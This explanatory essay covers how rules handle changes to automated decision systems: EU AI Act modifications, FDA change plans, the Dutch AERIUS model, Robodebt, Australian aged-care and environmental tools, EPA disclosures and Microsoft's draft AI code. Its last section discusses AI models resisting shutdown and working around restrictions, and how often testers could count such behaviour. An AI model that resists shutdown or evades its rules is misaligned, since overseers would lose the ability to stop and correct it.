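Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper produced with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, explains when a change to an AI system is substantial. The original assessment must not have foreseen or planned for the change, and the change must either affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance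 don't count as substantial.

This makes sense as a safeguard, because a quick fix can introduce a new fault. But the boundary is unclear. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses an approved system to rank job applicants. If it starts using the system to promote existing staff, feeds in attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Several smaller changes are harder to classify:

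- The retailer applies the system to all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model on the latest year's applications, which may shift accuracy between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

Changing the goals of an adaptable system by adjusting its weights may require a new assessment, even if the change is technically easy. A user who substantially modifies the system also takes on the provider's legal duties.

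Judging updates one system at a time can miss a risk. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how closely to watch them afterwards. The first program's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan the vendor declared in advance, and its accuracy improves. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, so the unchanged monitoring program may raise alarms too late. Similarly, in the Marvin game, a more accurate program made workers' experience out of date.

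An assessment also adds to the cost of switching rules. In the worked example from economics, keeping a rule open to revision was worth 12 when the cost of switching was 10. If a fresh assessment adds 30 to that cost, the gain drops to 3. A provider would then have little reason to look for improvements, though the assessment may be worth its cost to the public if it stops bad updates.

Two features of EU law make correction cheaper. EU product guidance lets a manufacturer reuse old tests for anything the change didn't affect. And for most of the listed purposes, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, which means the company that made the mistake also judges whether it has fixed it.

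Urgent faults are the hardest case because Article 20 requires immediate correction, but an unforeseen fix may count as a substantial modification and need a new assessment first. The provider can disable the system in the meantime, which works well if people have a safe alternative.

CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of changes that do and don't qualify, as EU medical device regulators have done. That would help, but providers would still have reason to describe their planned changes broadly. A plan to "improve accuracy using new data" could cover almost any retraining, so assessors would need to insist on testable limits.

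### Postponed dates and old systems

None of the high-risk duties apply yet, so there is no record of whether they lead to better or faster corrections. The Omnibus postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are finished.

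The rules for older systems may discourage revision. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that began selling hiring software in 2026 could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely by leaving the software alone, but would have to comply with all of them if it significantly redesigned the software in 2029.

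Lawmakers often exempt existing products because applying new requirements to everything at once is expensive. But this exemption favours systems that nobody has improved, which are also the most likely to have drifted. Minor repairs probably won't end the exemption, so its main effect will be on major redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change, which limits the problem for tools such as benefit calculators.

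### Approving medical updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way to approve changes in advance. Normally a manufacturer needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change that follows the plan without applying again.

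The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that each must achieve.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and in combination.

Suppose a program looks for tumours in scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, provided the program still finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed test and raises no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer can immediately release a version that finds 94% if it also meets the limit on false alarms, but not one that finds 90%. If the manufacturer also wants the program to detect heart disease, it needs a new application because that is a new use.

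This resembles a tuna management procedure because people decide what the evidence must show before they see it. It suits slow drift, where the manufacturer can foresee that scanners and patients will change. It is less useful for a fault nobody imagined, because the plan won't include the repair. A fixed test can also become outdated. If the test images come from old scanners, a program could keep passing while it gets worse on the scanners hospitals now use.

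Plans are voluntary, and writing one takes work that pays off only if the manufacturer expects to update often.

### The Dutch nitrogen calculator

Under Dutch environmental law, a challenge to individual permits can expose a whole model to scrutiny. Farms, traffic and factories release nitrogen compounds that settle on protected heaths and bogs, where they help common plants crowd out rare ones. The government program AERIUS calculates how much nitrogen a proposed project would add to each protected site. The result largely determines whether the project needs a permit.

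In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ruled on permits that relied on AERIUS. It was concerned that people contesting a partly automated decision couldn't check the choices, data and assumptions behind it, which would put them at a disadvantage against the authorities. It required the government to publish these fully, in good time and without waiting for a request.

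This was a duty to disclose, and the court did not tell the government which assumptions to adopt. But disclosure allowed opponents to dispute the model itself as well as the figures entered for one farm. A successful challenge to the model affects every permit that uses it.

AERIUS ignored nitrogen from road traffic beyond 5 kilometres, although it followed other sources much further. In January 2021 the Council of State found that the government hadn't adequately justified this limit for a motorway project. The government then revised the rule for everyone by adopting a single limit of 25 kilometres for all sources.

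The thresholds have changed even more. Dutch law measures deposits in mol, and one mol of nitrogen weighs about 14 grams. Under a national programme that began in 2015, a project needed no permit if it added no more than 0.05 mol per hectare a year. The Council of State struck down the programme in May 2019 because the programme had allowed permits based on uncertain future conservation benefits. Without the old threshold, a project could need further assessment if its calculated deposit was as little as 0.005 mol, the smallest amount that AERIUS rounds up to 0.01.

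In 2025 the government proposed raising the lower limit 200-fold, to 1 mol, arguing that the model can't reliably attribute smaller deposits to a single project. If that is right, the change is partly a correction, because the old threshold required more precision than the model has. But it is also a choice about who bears the risk. A hundred projects that each add 0.9 mol to the same heath would all stay below the threshold but together add 90 mol, which could be harmful even if each project's share is uncertain.

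The Dutch experience also shows how disruptive a late correction can be. Many farmers who had relied on the old thresholds in good faith had no valid permission after 2019. A court that can only uphold or annul a programme cannot easily phase in a better one.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme let people appeal individual decisions, but those appeals did not lead the government to correct the rule behind them. From 2015 to 2019 the government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A program took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

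Someone might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, lose their job, and then claim benefits while correctly reporting no income. Averaging their earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight. The program would treat them as having hidden that amount for 13 fortnights and could demand that they repay benefits to which they were entitled. The tax figure was accurate, but the program wrongly assumed steady earnings among people whose earnings were often irregular.

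Some people appealed, and from 2017, members of an administrative tribunal found in individual cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a decision would have been public and would have affected other cases. It kept using the method on other people until November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court case it could not defend.

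A royal commission, a formal public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in 2023. According to iTnews, its 57 recommendations included better legal and ethical governance of automated decisions. The Attorney-General is now developing a framework for the use of such decisions across federal agencies.

People often cite Robodebt as a warning against automation, which let the department raise debts on a scale that staff checking each case could not have matched. But staff could have made the same mistake by hand, and officials had warnings that the method was unlawful long before they stopped using it. A duty to review the formula after the first successful appeals could have ended its use more than two years earlier.

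### An aged-care tool that assessors couldn't override

In November 2025 Australia made a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory for aged care. Human assessors collect information about an older person, and the tool classifies how much support the government will fund. iTnews reported in 2026 that many people had asked for reassessment because their health had worsened, but the tool then put them at a lower level of support. The assessors had no power to override it.

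A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many assessments the tool made and how many of the requests were justified. Many errors probably never led to a request, because frail people may not have the energy or help to make one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, confirmed in April 2026 that it was looking into the matter.

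A cross-party group of senators then passed a bill through the upper house to restore assessors' ability to override the tool. The bill would require the tool to support their professional judgement, not replace it. It had yet to pass the lower house when iTnews reported on it.

The bill would help people whose assessor can see that a classification is wrong. The child-welfare study in Allegheny County gives some reason to think assessors can spot such errors, since staff there who heard the calls themselves spotted many scores that were too low. An aged-care assessor who has visited someone at home has similar independent information.

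But the bill as described would not require anyone to fix the tool. If the tool gives too little weight to dementia, for instance, assessors would have to correct the same mistake in case after case, and some would miss it. The department could avoid this by looking for patterns in the overrides and the 834 review requests and revising the formula when it finds one.

Australia may be moving away from these duties in disability support. iTnews reports that a government bill would let computer systems make decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that it would make automated decisions harder to review.

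Outsiders often can't tell where such systems are used. In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a review of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they automated decisions, and none had published a policy on doing so. It is hard for people to complain about a formula if they don't know it decided their case.

### Case-by-case judgement in environmental approvals

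Similar arguments have arisen over Australia's main environmental law, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act. Developers must get approval for projects likely to have a significant impact on matters such as threatened species or the Great Barrier Reef. A government-commissioned review in 2020 considered automating approval of low-risk projects, and later proposals would use AI to speed up approvals more generally.

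In *Robodebt for the environment?* (2026), the ecologist David Lindenmayer opposed those proposals. He argued that the law is too vague for a machine to apply, that many threatened species lack basic data, and that experienced assessors know when to distrust a dataset or consult local people. A system trained on past approvals would also learn from decisions that had failed to stop the loss of wildlife. He would let AI compile information or draft preliminary assessments, but not decide whether harm is acceptable.

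Nay, Huggins and Deane (2021), in *Automated Decision-Making and Environmental Impact Assessments*, had reached a similar conclusion but took a more favourable view of vagueness. They argued that an open phrase such as "likely significant impact" lets decision-makers consider any kind of effect and keep up with changes in science and public values. A vague standard can therefore be updated to some extent without being rewritten. If people learn that noise harms whales, an assessor can start treating noise as significant straight away, whereas a program that measures only habitat loss will ignore noise until someone rewrites it.

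Coding a legal standard can also narrow it unintentionally. Nay and colleagues give the example of a program that counts only a project's direct effects. Australian courts have read the law to include indirect effects, such as what happens downstream of a dam. The program would apply the wrong rule consistently, and that consistency might make it look reliable.

Their claim that automated systems mostly couldn't interpret context or give adequate reasons for a decision is now dated. Current language models can read a long submission, compare it with court rulings and write detailed reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer. But their legal objection doesn't depend on the technology. When Australian law gives a minister discretion, failing to exercise it is an error that a court can review, and a minister who simply adopts a program's result risks making that error.

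Leaving everything to judgement also causes problems. The 2020 review called the assessment process convoluted, slow and expensive, and people with broad discretion made the approvals under which wildlife declined. Lindenmayer recommends clear, enforceable national standards, better data and more skilled assessors. Clear standards would make human decisions more consistent, but they would remove one of his objections to automation.

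A sensible division would automate thresholds where the data are good and mistakes are reversible, with scheduled reviews, and leave people to decide cases of unusual or permanent harm. Appeals alone would not keep the automated thresholds up to date. Nay and colleagues report that for most key decisions in the process, Australian courts could examine only whether officials had followed the law, not whether they had made a good choice. Under that kind of review, a court could not overturn a lawful threshold just because it was outdated.

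### What the US Environmental Protection Agency discloses

The US government requires agencies to publish a yearly list of how they use AI. The National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), written by a law firm, examined the EPA's list, which has 82 items, some retired or still in trials. Many of the items are routine, such as scheduling and comparing documents.

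The EPA classed only one system in use as "high-impact". The system helps decide which large producers of hazardous waste to inspect, and the EPA trained it on past compliance records. If inspectors rarely visited a certain kind of plant, the records contain few violations there, so the model may rank those plants as low risk and inspectors may continue to skip them. New inspections will then seem to confirm the ranking. The agency could test for this by choosing a tenth of its inspections at random.

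The EPA also uses machine learning to rank scientific papers for its regular reviews of air pollution standards. The agency doesn't class this use as high-impact, but it matters for revision because a system that favours papers resembling past ones could push a surprising finding down the list. This is a risk rather than a known failure, and a good ranking system might also find important papers that staff would have missed.

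Federal policy also requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact system. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) gives one side of a dispute over these documents. PEER, which supports public employees on environmental issues, and the Free Information Group requested them in March 2026. The EPA withheld its "Final Impact assessments" under a legal exemption that protects internal discussions before a decision, and said it had no records in 13 other requested categories. The groups appealed in September.

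The exemption has a legitimate purpose, since officials may write less frankly if they expect publication. That concern is a weaker reason for withholding the finished assessment of a system already in use. The Dutch court required the government to publish AERIUS's assumptions so that people could contest them. Without the EPA's assessments, outsiders know that the inspection model exists but can't check whether the agency considered the gap in the model's training data.

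### Microsoft's draft code

Companies can also impose duties on themselves. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

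The code addresses an assumption behind the AI Act's stop button, which is that the system won't try to avoid it. The button is of little use if a capable system can avoid it, so it makes sense to train the system not to try. A written code gives testers a clear standard, because they can count how often a model resists shutdown or evades a restriction. It doesn't solve the problem of finding an objective that reliably prevents this behaviour.

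A voluntary code also has a different legal effect from the duties in the AI Act. Microsoft can improve or weaken its code whenever it likes. Someone harmed by a Microsoft model can't rely on the code the way a Dutch objector could rely on the Council of State's ruling. A model that accepts shutdown still has the same fault when someone switches it back on, unless Microsoft or a regulator has made somebody responsible for repairing it.
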